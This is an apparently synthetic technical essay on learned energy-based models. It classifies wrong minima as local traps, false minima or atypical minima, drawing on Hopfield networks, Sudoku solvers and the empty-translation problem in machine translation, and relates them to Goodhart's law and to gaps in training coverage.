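# Extremal Goodhart as an explanation of spurious minima in learned energies

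## Learned energies, inference by minimization and Goodhart's law

An energy-based model is a machine-learning model that assigns a number, called an energy, to every candidate answer to a problem. The energy is low if the candidate fits the problem and high if it does not. To get an answer, a search procedure looks for a candidate with low energy, and whichever candidate it ends on is the answer. An ordinary neural network needs no search because it computes its prediction in one pass from input to output. The name comes from statistical physics, where a system at a given temperature is more likely to be in a particular low-energy state than in a particular high-energy state.

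Inference by minimization depends on low energy corresponding to correctness, a correspondence the model learns from a limited set of examples. When an optimizer searches hard for the minimum, the lowest point is sometimes a wrong answer. Goodhart's law, an observation from economics about measures used as targets, suggests several explanations for such failures.

### Energy, probability and the lowest point

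Let x be the problem and y a candidate answer. In Sudoku, x is the set of printed clues and y is a complete grid. The learned energy E(x, y) is a function, usually a neural network, that takes both and returns one number. Training lowers this number for known solutions and raises it for competing candidates. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) describes this principle as common in energy-based learning.

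Energies turn into probabilities through a formula that Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, take as their starting point:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of exp(−E) over every candidate (an integral if y is continuous), and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A candidate whose energy is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable. Computing Z is usually infeasible. For example, a Sudoku with 50 empty cells has 9^50 possible fillings, about 5 × 10^47. But Z is the same for all candidates to one problem, so it cancels when we compare the probabilities of any two.

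Such a function has two uses. Sampling draws candidates at random with the probabilities p, while minimization looks for the candidate with the lowest energy, which is also the most probable one. The results can differ a lot. Suppose one candidate has energy 1 and a hundred others have energy 2 each. Minimization, if it works, returns the first candidate every time. Sampling returns it less than 3% of the time, because the hundred others together have about 37 times its probability.

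An energy does not have to be interpreted probabilistically. Dai and Du point out that minimization is a usable prediction rule even when the energy corresponds to no proper distribution. They add that some training methods never fit a distribution and only make the search reach the right answer. What a low energy means then depends entirely on the training.

### Descent, with and without noise

If y consists of continuous numbers and the energy is differentiable, the standard search is gradient descent on the candidate answer. The gradient ∇E points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and each step moves y a little the other way:

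y ← y − η ∇E(x, y)

The step size η sets how far. The network's own parameters stay fixed throughout; only the answer changes. Langevin dynamics is the same step with added noise:

y ← y − η ∇E(x, y) + √(2η) ξ

where ξ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

A one-dimensional example shows both. The quadratic energy E = (y − 3)²/2 has gradient y − 3 and is lowest at the right answer, y = 3. The example starts at y = 0 with η = 0.5, which makes the noise term equal to ξ, and the first three draws of ξ are 0.4, −1.1 and 0.7.

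| Step | Descent: y | Energy | Langevin: y | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.50 | 0 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.9 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.28 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 2.625 | 0.07 | 2.875 | 0.01 |

Plain descent halves the distance to 3 at every step, which cuts the energy to a quarter each time. The noisy run goes uphill at its second step, which only wastes time here. But on an energy with several dips, an uphill move can carry the search out of a shallow dip that plain descent would never leave. Hoover and colleagues found randomness important in their puzzle solver for this reason.

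Over a long run, the noisy version keeps scattering around 3. With very small steps the scatter matches p, which for this energy is a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1. With η = 0.5 the variance is 1.33. Practitioners often accept such errors. Some also choose the size of the noise by hand, as Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) do in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*. With less noise than the formula prescribes, the procedure moves from sampling towards minimization.

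The quadratic is an unusually easy example because it has only one minimum. If a network can compute the position of that minimum directly, no search is necessary, and Dai and Du use this to show that ordinary prediction is a special case of energy minimization. An energy over the many cells of a puzzle or the pixels of an image can have many minima, and the end point of the search then depends on its starting point. Discrete answers also need different search steps. For instance, Hoover and colleagues' solver revises a Sudoku grid one cell at a time.

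### Best-of-N and the measurement of pressure

Selection requires no gradient, only drawing N candidates from some starting distribution, computing the energy of each and keeping the one with the lowest energy. This is best-of-N selection with −E as the score. It is easy to combine with descent. For example, the Energy-Based Transformers of Gladstone and colleagues can refine several random starting guesses by descent and return the one that ends with the lowest energy.

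Optimization pressure is the general term for how hard either procedure searches. The number of descent steps or the number N of candidates can measure it, but steps and candidates are different units, so researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting distribution instead. The KL divergence is the average, over the answers the search returns, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the search and its probability at the start. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

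For best-of-N the calculation is short. Let u be the share of the starting distribution that has higher energy than a given candidate, so that the best candidates have u close to 1. The candidate wins if the other N − 1 draws all have higher energy, which happens with probability u^(N−1), and any of the N draws may be the winner. Selection therefore multiplies its probability density by N·u^(N−1). The logarithm of this factor is ln N + (N − 1) ln u, and among winners ln u averages −1/N. Hence

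KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Choosing the best of 2 candidates amounts to 0.2 nats, the best of 10 to 1.4 nats, and the best of 100 to 3.6 nats. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in the number of candidates, N, adds about 2.3 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested up to N = 60,000, which is only about 10 nats.

The formula assumes that no two candidates tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that it can be badly wrong when there are few distinct answers. If a generator has just two equally likely answers with different energies, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, however large N becomes. The true divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. For a puzzle where the generator keeps producing the same few grids, the formula gives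 an upper bound, possibly a loose one.

Using the KL divergence to compare different kinds of search raises a worse difficulty. In the quadratic example, if the starting points are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the answers after two descent steps have mean 2.25 and standard deviation 0.25. Their distribution is 3.4 nats from the starting one, the same divergence as best-of-N with N of about 85. After ten steps the divergence is 10.9 nats, and it keeps growing by about 0.7 nats a step, yet the mean answer has risen only to 2.997. Most of the late divergence comes from squeezing the answers onto a single point, which hardly changes them.

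Gao and colleagues found the same problem in language models. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself towards high scores, took far more KL divergence than best-of-N did, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. They concluded that KL divergence gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare methods. We can therefore infer little about how many descent steps are safe from a limit in nats established for best-of-N.

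### Where minimization is in use

Gladstone and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no publicly known foundation model (a large general-purpose model) was yet energy-based. Their own Energy-Based Transformers were small by comparison and used descent to predict the next word of a text or the next frame of a video and to remove noise from images.

Puzzles are the other main testing ground. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) built a solver for Sudoku, mazes, graph coloring and the N-queens problem (placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another). Their energy function scores an internal state, which the network decodes into an answer. The solver uses the energy's gradient to refine the state, stops when the gradient is nearly zero, and chooses the lowest-energy result from several attempts. Hoover and colleagues' solver works on the same kinds of puzzle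 with a far smaller energy function, modelled on one that John Hopfield and David Tank designed by hand in the 1980s.

In planning, the candidate y is a whole sequence of states and actions. Dai and Du write its energy as a sum of separate terms for physical feasibility, typical behavior, the destination and each obstacle, so a new task requires only a new term.

In January 2026 the company Logical Intelligence announced pilot programs for Kona 1.0, an energy-based reasoning system, and appointed the AI researcher Yann LeCun to chair its research board. LeCun has long held that "true reasoning should be formulated as an optimization problem". There was little public evidence of Kona's performance at that point. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Yann LeCun joins Logical Intelligence as founding chair of research board*, reported a live demonstration and the company's statement that Kona solves Sudoku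 faster than leading language models.

Optimizing a language model's responses with a reward model has the same mathematical form and is much more common. A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. Many developers train one, then select or train for responses with a high predicted rating. If r is the predicted rating, then E = −r is an energy, and picking the highest-rated of N responses is the best-of-N procedure described above. Experiments on reward models are therefore evidence about learned energies, though their starting distribution is a capable language model instead of random noise.

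### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, said that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The modern form, which most people know, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues trace this form to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

The law names a result and leaves the mechanism open. Scott Garrabrant's essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* separates four mechanisms. In its terms the goal is what someone really wants, and the proxy is the measure that they optimize in its place. Height and basketball supply an example of each:

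- **Regressional:** choosing by a noisy proxy also chooses for the noise, so the chosen item is worse than it scores (a random seven-footer is probably a weaker player than the best player, who is shorter).
- **Causal:** proxy and goal go together without the proxy causing the goal, so raising the proxy achieves nothing (someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller).
- **Extremal:** optimizing the proxy leads to conditions in which its earlier relation to the goal no longer holds (the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk).
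- **Adversarial:** an agent with other aims exploits the fact that someone is optimizing the proxy (hopeful players lie about their height).

For a learned energy, low energy is the proxy and the goal is a correct answer or, for images, a realistic one. How closely the two agree varies between systems, and sometimes they hardly agree at all. On arithmetic problems, *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.073 between the final energy and the size of the error. The energy may never have tracked the error on those problems, in which case there was no good measure for optimization to ruin. Or it may have tracked the error among ordinary candidates and stopped doing so once minimization had pushed all the energies down, as Goodhart's law would predict.

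Some failures may come from a weak search rather than a flawed proxy. Even when the energy is sound, a search can run out of steps or stop in a local minimum with higher energy than the right answer. Chen and colleagues note that iterative solvers can converge to wrong answers as well as right ones. Dai and Du caution that training with a limited number of steps does not by itself guarantee better answers from a longer run. When minimizing a learned energy gives a wrong answer, which of the four variants of Goodhart's law explains it, if any?

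## Three ways a minimum of a learned energy can be wrong

When a search returns a wrong answer and we know the right one, the quickest way to diagnose the error is to compare their energies. If the wrong answer has higher energy, it is a local minimum and the search missed a better candidate. If the wrong answer has lower energy, the error is in the learned energy, and a more thorough search will only find the same wrong answer more reliably.

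When the wrong answer has the lower energy, there are still two possibilities. The model may give that answer too high a probability, which makes it a false minimum. But a model whose probabilities are all correct can still have its lowest energy at a point that looks nothing like the data, because the single most probable candidate need not resemble the ordinary ones. Such a point is an atypical minimum. Comparing two energies cannot distinguish a false minimum from an atypical one, so it is also necessary to check whether the wrong answer appears more often in samples from the model than in the data.

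| Case | Energy of the wrong answer, against the right one | Its frequency among samples, against the data | More search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local trap | Higher | Not needed for the diagnosis | Helps |
| False minimum | Lower | Too high | Hurts |
| Atypical minimum | Lower | About right | Hurts |

When a problem has many right answers, as with images, the energies of real examples held out of training can replace the energy of a single right answer.

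### Local traps in Hopfield networks

The classic local traps come from a model of memory. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that recovers a whole stored pattern from a part of it. Each of its N neurons is either on or off, written here as +1 and −1 (the original used 1 and 0). To store n patterns μ¹ to μⁿ, the rule sets the connection between neurons i and j to

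T_ij = Σ_s μ_i^s μ_j^s, with T_ii = 0

so two neurons that usually agree across the patterns get a positive connection. The energy of any state μ is

E(μ) = −½ Σ_(i≠j) T_ij μ_i μ_j

To recall a pattern, the network updates one randomly chosen neuron at a time, setting it to the sign of its total input Σ_j T_ij μ_j. Every change lowers the energy, so the network descends until no single flip would lower it further.

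Stored patterns are usually resting places. With the network in pattern 1, the input to neuron i is

(N − 1) μ_i¹ + Σ_(s≠1) μ_i^s Σ_(j≠i) μ_j^s μ_j¹

The first term pushes the neuron towards its stored value. The second is crosstalk, the interference from the other patterns. If the patterns are random, crosstalk is a sum of (n − 1)(N − 1) random signs, with mean zero and standard deviation √((n − 1)(N − 1)). With 10 patterns in 100 neurons, the push is 99 and the crosstalk is typically about 30, so crosstalk rarely flips a neuron.

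But the rule also creates stable states that nobody stored. When Hopfield started a network of 30 neurons with five stored patterns from random states, about 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern, 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, traced many such states to triples of memories and gave an example with 16 neurons. The energies in the last column follow from the formula above.

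| State | Neurons 1–8 | Neurons 9–16 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory 1 | ++++−−−− | ++−+−+−− | −104 |
| Memory 2 | ++++−−−− | −−+−+−++ | −104 |
| Memory 3 | ++−−++−− | +−−++−−+ | −104 |
| Mixture | ++++−−−− | +−−++−−+ | −72 |

At each neuron, the mixture takes the value that at least two of the three memories share. It is stable because flipping any one of 12 neurons raises the energy by 10 units, and flipping any one of the other four raises it by 42. But its energy is well above that of the memories, so it is only a local minimum. Four flips turn the mixture into memory 1, taking the energy to −62, −64, −78 and then −104, and only the first flip raises it.

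Noise gets the network over that step. Suppose a neuron makes a flip that raises the energy by ΔE with probability 1/(1 + exp(ΔE/T)), where the temperature T sets the amount of noise. At T = 5, each of the 12 weakly held neurons in the mixture flips about 12% of the time when its turn comes. In a memory, every flip raises the energy by 26 and happens about 0.5% of the time. The noisy network therefore leaves the mixture quickly and stays in a memory for much longer.

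Unlearning is a different fix because it changes the energy, not the search. Hopfield and colleagues started the network in a random state, let it settle, and then applied the storage rule to the final state with a small negative weight ε. This raises the energy of whatever state the search found. In their test with 32 neurons, five memories and ε = 0.01, unlearning reduced the total share of random starts that ended in spurious states. It also evened out how often the network reached each memory. The easiest memory to reach drew three times as many starts as the hardest before unlearning, and 1.4 times as many afterward.

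The 16-neuron example shows why unlearning destabilizes mixtures more than memories. Unlearning the mixture once raises its own energy by 120ε and each memory's by only 24ε. At ε = 0.01, the mixture stops being stable after 34 rounds, while the weakest input holding any memory in place has dropped only from 13 to about 10.6. In practice, some rounds unlearn the memories themselves, and Hopfield and colleagues warn that too much unlearning destroys them.

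None of this is a Goodhart effect. The mixture lies among the stored patterns, agreeing with each memory at 12 of 16 neurons, so the search has not moved far from them. A better search both lowers the energy and improves the answer, which is the opposite of what Goodhart's law predicts.

### Wrong fixed points in a puzzle solver

Something very similar happens in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recent neural network. It solves a puzzle by repeatedly passing an internal state through the same module, then decoding the final state into an answer. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied it on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles of which it solves 55.0%. They found that the state sometimes settles at a fixed point, where further passes no longer change it, even though the decoded grid is wrong. In other runs, the state stays near such a point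 for many passes and then jumps to the solution.

For one puzzle, a map of the region around both fixed points showed that the model reached the solution in one or two passes if it started closer to the right one, but if it started closer to the wrong one, it stayed there for a long time or forever.

Ren and Liu compared this with a local minimum. They counted conflicts in the decoded grid, meaning repeats of a digit within a row, column or box. On the straight line from the wrong fixed point to the right one, the count rises slightly and then drops to zero, so the wrong point lies in a shallow dip, like the mixture state above.

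The comparison has limits. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that the model minimizes this count. The test in the table is also one-sided, because the count is never negative and is zero for every legal grid, so no wrong answer could score lower than the right one. A wrong answer could at most tie, if the model returned a legal grid that did not match the printed clues.

The better evidence is that extra attempts help. Ren and Liu gave the model relabelled versions of each puzzle (every 3 becomes a 7, say), ran ten saved versions of the network from different points in training, and took a majority vote among the runs that finished. Relabelling alone raised accuracy to 73.2%, and both methods together raised it to 85.4%. Much the same network could therefore reach right answers from a different starting point. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their solver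 does descend a learned energy, and they found lower energies at solved endpoints than at wrong ones.

But the Hierarchical Reasoning Model also fails in a way that more passes make worse. On very easy puzzles, with only a row or a single cell missing, it often finds the solution and then moves away from it. It stayed at the solution only about 75% of the time. Ren and Liu attribute this to the training set, which contained only very hard puzzles and so gave the model little training in staying near a solution. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training set removed the failure. Combined with the extra attempts, this also brought accuracy on the hard puzzles to 96.9%.

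### False minima

Starting a search at the right answer, as those easy puzzles nearly do, is a useful test of any energy. If descent then ends at a wrong answer, that answer must have lower energy than the right one, because descent only lowers the energy.

Hopfield ran this test in 1982. He started the network in each of its stored patterns and let it change until it was stable. With five patterns in 100 neurons, the network almost always stayed at the stored pattern. With 15 patterns, about half drifted to states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended far from where they had started. Those distant states had lower energy than the correct patterns, so they were false minima. Adding noise or searching longer therefore would not repair an overloaded Hopfield network, because its errors don't come only from getting stuck in local minima.

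Lower energy goes with worse recall in the overloaded network, which is the form of a Goodhart failure, but that alone doesn't show which variant it is. Here, crosstalk between too many patterns creates false minima right next to the training data. A false minimum could also lie in a region that training never reached, as the extremal explanation holds, or where random error in the energy happens to be large and negative.

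One energy can have both local traps and false minima. Suppose a single descent reaches the right answer with probability 10% and a false minimum with probability 0.1%, and otherwise ends in a local trap. If we run N descents and keep the result with the lowest energy, that result is right if at least one run reached the right answer and none reached a false minimum. The probability of this is 0.999^N − 0.899^N.

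| Number of descents, N | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 44 | 95% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

Up to 44 descents, running more of them mostly helps the search avoid local traps, but after that it mostly makes the search more likely to find the false minimum. If we stopped the experiment at N = 40, we might conclude that this energy gets safer the harder we minimize it. The energy test can reveal the problem earlier, because it needs only one run that ends at a lower energy than the right answer.

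### Atypical minima

Consider an energy with no errors at all. Let y be a list of 3,072 numbers, as many as in a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, and let

E(y) = ½‖y‖²

which is half the sum of the squared numbers. The corresponding distribution is the standard normal: every number is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the data really are pure noise of this kind, so that the energy matches them exactly.

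Its minimum is the point where every number is zero, with energy 0. If zero stands for medium grey, that point is a uniform grey image. A typical sample looks like television static. Each number contributes ½ to the energy on average, with a variance of ½, so the total has a mean of 1,536 and a standard deviation of √1,536, or about 39. Practically all samples have energies between 1,400 and 1,700. The probability density at the grey image is about 10^667 times the density at a typical image, but sampling will never produce anything like the grey image because typical images are so much more numerous.

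Even a little minimization moves a point away from the data. One step of plain descent with η = 0.5 halves every number and cuts the energy from 1,536 to 384, which is 29 standard deviations below the mean. Langevin dynamics avoids this because its noise restores the variation that the descent step removes.

The same thing happens with discrete answers. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of methods for generating text, points out that if a coin has probability 0.51 of landing heads, the most probable outcome of 100 flips is 100 heads. That sequence is only about seven times as probable as any particular sequence with 51 heads, but there are about 10^29 sequences with 51 heads, so the most probable sequence is an unrealistic record of coin flips.

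### The empty translation

Machine translation is the best-studied real case. A translation model that writes word by word assigns every complete translation a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. The negative logarithm of this product is an energy, as Dai and Du note for all models that generate one piece at a time. Finding the most probable translation therefore means minimizing this energy.

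Machine translation researchers have long distinguished search errors from model errors. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, defines a search error as a failure to find the highest-scoring translation, and a model error as the model giving a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. By these definitions, a local trap is a search error, while false and atypical minima are both model errors.

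The usual search method, beam search, keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations, extends each by one word, and again keeps the best. Greedy search is beam search that keeps only one. Neither is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduces a search that is guaranteed to find it. Adding a word cannot raise a translation's probability, so the search can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne ran it on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set and measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

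| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for just over half of the sentences, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). Ordinary beam search gives decent translations only because it fails to find the minimum. Even a beam of 100 missed it for 53.6% of the sentences, although wide beams already made translations somewhat worse by making them too short.

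The collapse disappeared when Stahlberg and Byrne forced the exact search to return a translation of the same length as the human one. This search was feasible on roughly half of the test set, where it scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for a beam of 10. So among translations of the right length, the model's ranking is reliable even for the translations it ranks highest. Requiring only that a translation be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence did not work, because many outputs were then barely longer than that minimum.

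An empty translation has lower energy than the right one, so it is not a local trap. Researchers disagree about whether it is a false or an atypical minimum. Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the choice to look for the most probable translation. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. On held-out sentences from the training domain, the samples reproduced the lengths and word statistics of human translations fairly well, while beam search outputs deviated from them.

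The empty translation was rare. It appeared among the 1,000 samples for 7% to 29% of those sentences, depending on the language pair, and then only about once. It can still be the most probable output because the model spreads the rest of its probability over so many others. If a sentence has a million equally probable good translations, each has a probability of about one in a million, so an empty output with a probability of one in 10,000 is about 100 times more probable than any of them.

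Samples with the right average length don't show whether a perfect model would give the empty translation one chance in 10,000. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that it might well do so, because its training data contain some bad outputs. Suppose that a fraction ε of the training examples has one of 10 bad outputs in place of a good one. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a good one remains the most probable as long as ε is below one third. If a task has 2^100 equally good answers, as writing the abstract of a paper might, ε must be below 8 × 10^−30. Any realistic amount of noise then makes a bad output the most probable, however well the model is trained.

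Whether a minimum counts as atypical or false depends on the standard of correctness. If a model has accurately learned the rate of empty outputs in its training data, its empty minimum is atypical by the standard of that data but false by the standard of competent translators, who do not leave sentences blank. Ordinary learning error may also contribute. In Stahlberg and Byrne's study, a larger and more carefully tuned model had empty minima for only 25.8% of the sentences, half the smaller model's figure. If the smaller model's probabilities had already been right, better training should not have halved the figure, unless the two training sets contained different amounts of noise.

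In *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, Eikema (2024) finds none of the existing explanations complete. Eikema argues that a model spreads its probability over so many outputs because it has to generalize to sentences it has never seen. Good minima are then possible, but we should not expect them. This account is closer to the extremal explanation than the coin example is, because it partly depends on unfamiliar inputs.

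### Does it persist in larger language models?

Yoshida and colleagues extended the exact search to the language model LLaMA-7B and gave it 1,000 instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them. The rate fell to 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model fine-tuned to follow instructions, presumably because the fine-tuning examples always contained a full response. Some of the non-empty minima were also bad, such as repetitions of the prompt, but most were good. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) likewise concludes that larger scale has not eliminated the problem.

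The pattern across prompts favors the atypical reading. When an input has only one good answer, so that probability isn't split among several, the minimum is usually that answer. LLaMA's non-empty minima mostly came from factual questions with a single answer, while the fine-tuned models failed mainly on open-ended requests. According to *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), the problem also seems absent when models inflect words, a task with essentially one right answer per input.

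Seven billion parameters is small by 2026 standards. The evidence for larger or newer models is mixed and mostly about beam search, which minimizes far less thoroughly. *Salute the Classic* (2024) found that wider beams hardly changed how well a language model fine-tuned for German–English translation preserved meaning. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that wider beams caused a multilingual translation system to produce more output in the wrong language and lowered its BLEU scores.

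People have changed how they use beam search anyway. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) compared beam sizes across 124 target languages but tried nothing wider than 7 because of the earlier findings. It found that the best width varies a lot between languages. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes beam search as largely abandoned for chat and creative writing.

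### A Goodhart effect or the wrong computation?

An atypical minimum looks just like extremal Goodhart if we observe only probability and quality. Eikema and Aziz cite work on open-ended text in which more probable passages got better human ratings up to a point and worse ratings beyond it, even with length held fixed. When probability is a proxy for quality, the relation holds among ordinary outputs and reverses at the extreme, which fits Garrabrant's definition well enough.

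Still, we think this is better called a mistake about what to compute. Under the extremal explanation, spurious minima arise because training never tied the energy to the goal in the regions that strong search reaches. The coin example has no such region. We could train on every sequence of flips, in the right proportions, and 100 heads would still have the lowest energy. More data and better negative samples don't move an atypical minimum, so counting such cases as evidence for the extremal explanation would lead readers to the wrong remedy.

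The remedies that work change the computation or the target. If we want realistic outputs, we can sample. If we want one good output, Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and returns the one that is on average most similar to the others. An empty translation resembles none of them, so the rule won't choose it, however probable it is. On METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, the rule averaged 30.2 over the six translation directions on held-out data with only 30 samples, against 29.4 for beam search. It did worse than beam search in some cases, such as English to German on news text, where it scored 31.5 against 34.9.

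Training can also move the minimum to a better output. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) describes a translation model whose beam search did worse than best-of-N with 10 samples. After further training that tied the model's probabilities to estimated translation quality, beam search did about as well as best-of-N with 100 samples. Minimizing the energy became useful again because it now measured quality instead of frequency.

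Eikema and Aziz add in a footnote that picking the most probable output is a case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, with a similarity measure that gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Minimization is therefore the right rule when a near miss is no better than any other wrong answer, which makes no sense for a translation but is what we want for a Sudoku. A correctly learned Sudoku energy has its minimum at the only solution, so a wrong grid with lower energy can only be a false minimum. In an image model, a strange picture at the minimum may only be atypical, like the grey square above. But atypicality doesn't explain strange pictures at the end of a long sampling run, because sampling from a correct energy should return typical images.

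## How training leaves parts of an energy unconstrained

Training adjusts an energy only at the training data and at negative samples, which are candidates that a sampler produces during training so that training can raise their energy. Together, these make up the covered region. Outside it, the energy depends on the network's starting parameters and on how the network extrapolates. A long enough sampling run may end outside the covered region, which would explain the strange pictures.

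### The likelihood gradient

The usual training method, maximum likelihood, looks for the parameters θ that make the training data as probable as possible. For a single example y, this means minimizing

−ln p_θ(y) = E_θ(y) + ln Z(θ)

Lowering every energy by the same amount achieves nothing, because the first term falls exactly as much as the second rises. Only the energy of the data relative to other candidates matters. Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all candidates, so the derivative of its logarithm is

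∂ ln Z / ∂θ = (1/Z) Σ_y exp(−E_θ(y)) · (−∂E_θ(y)/∂θ) = −Σ_y p_θ(y) ∂E_θ(y)/∂θ

This is minus the average of ∂E/∂θ over the model's own distribution. The gradient of the whole loss is therefore a difference of two averages:

(average of ∂E/∂θ over the data) − (average of ∂E/∂θ over the model)

A training step moves θ against this gradient, which lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of samples from the model. If the two distributions agree, the averages cancel and training stops.

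The first average is easy to compute, but the second requires new samples from p_θ at every update because θ has changed. Practitioners therefore run a sampler for a limited number of steps and treat its output as samples from p_θ, although the derivation is exact only if the output does follow that distribution.

### Five states

A model with five possible states shows what can go wrong. Its parameters are the states' energies, stored in a table with one entry per state. Each state's energy has derivative 1 with respect to its own entry and 0 with respect to the others. The gradient for a state is therefore p_data − p_negative, its share of the data minus its share of the negative samples.

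Suppose state 5 never occurs in the data and starts with an energy of −2, while the other four states start at 0. Suppose also that the sampler draws states 1 to 4 with the right relative probabilities but never reaches state 5.

| State | Share of data | Starting energy | Share of first negative samples | Gradient at first update | Final energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0 | 25% | +0.15 | −0.59 |
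| 2 | 30% | 0 | 25% | +0.05 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 20% | 0 | 25% | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 25% | −0.15 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0% | −2 | 0% | 0 | −2 |

A positive gradient lowers the energy and a negative one raises it. Training ends when the negative samples match the data. The gradient is then zero for every state, and the sampler returns the four real states in exactly the right proportions, even though state 5 still has the lowest energy. The finished model gives state 5 a probability of 62%, and minimizing the energy would return it every time.

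With correct sampling, state 5 would have made up 65% of the first negative samples, and its energy would have risen faster than that of any other state. Sampling state 5 only rarely helps very little. If one negative sample in a million were state 5 and the learning rate were 0.1, raising its energy by 1 would take ten million updates.

### What a network does between the samples

A neural network has no separate entry for each candidate. Its parameters affect all the energies at once, so an update based on some candidates also changes the energy of the rest. For a small learning rate α, the change at any candidate y is approximately

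ΔE(y) = −α [average of K(y, y⁺) over the data − average of K(y, y⁻) over the negative samples]

where K(y, y′) is the dot product of ∂E(y)/∂θ and ∂E(y′)/∂θ. It measures how strongly a change at y′ carries over to y. In the table, K is 1 for a state with itself and 0 for any two different states, which is why state 5 never moved.

Extrapolation can help by raising the energy of a bad state that no sample reached, or harm by lowering the energy of a harmless one. Suppose the network is the simplest possible, E(y) = w·y with w = 0 at the start, and all the data lie at y = 1 and the negative samples at y = 0. The gradient for w is 1 − 0 = 1, so an update with α = 0.1 sets w to −0.1. The energy at the data falls to −0.1, as it should. At y = 10, where there were no samples, it falls to −1, because the slope from the negative samples to the data continues past the data. The next update would reverse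 the slope if the sampler reached y = 10, but this never happens if the sampler stops at y = 1.

Real networks extrapolate in more complicated ways, and sometimes well. In *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, Du and Mordatch (2019) trained energies on small photographs and found that these energies gave unfamiliar images a lower likelihood than other likelihood-based models did. They also noted that many sampling steps made the images more saturated. An energy can thus be high on the unfamiliar images researchers choose for a test and still be low on images that only a long sampling run would find.

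### Where each training method looks

Training methods differ mainly in where they get their negative samples, or in what they use instead.

| Method | Where training constrains the energy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive divergence | Within a few sampling steps of the training data | Everything farther away |
| Persistent chains | Wherever samplers that continue from one update to the next have gone | Regions they have not reached |
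| Short runs from noise | At the points where runs of a fixed length end | Whatever a longer run would reach |
| Score matching | The slope at the data, or at noisy copies of them | Slopes elsewhere, and the relative depth of separate regions |
| Unrolled descent | The answer after a fixed number of steps | What happens at any later step |

Contrastive divergence starts the sampler at the training examples and runs it for a few steps. The examples are a sensible starting point if the model is already good, because they resemble the model's samples. But if the model has a low-energy region far from the data, the sampler will not reach it in so few steps.

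Persistent chains start each update where the previous one left them instead of restarting at the data, so over thousands of updates they can travel a long way, even with few steps per update. Du and Mordatch used a variant that stores past samples in a buffer and starts 95% of its runs from there and the rest from random noise.

Short-run training starts every sampling run from fresh noise and stops it after the same number of steps. Only the end point is used as a negative sample, so the earlier points affect the gradient only by determining where the run ends.

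Score matching needs no sampler. It fits −∇E to the gradient of the log data density, at the training examples or at noisy copies of them. Suppose the data form two distant clusters, one with 90% of the examples and one with 10%. Adding a constant to the energy around one cluster doesn't change the gradient inside either, so score matching without noise can leave the relative depths of the two energy minima wrong. Adding noise extends the fit only as far as the noisy copies spread.

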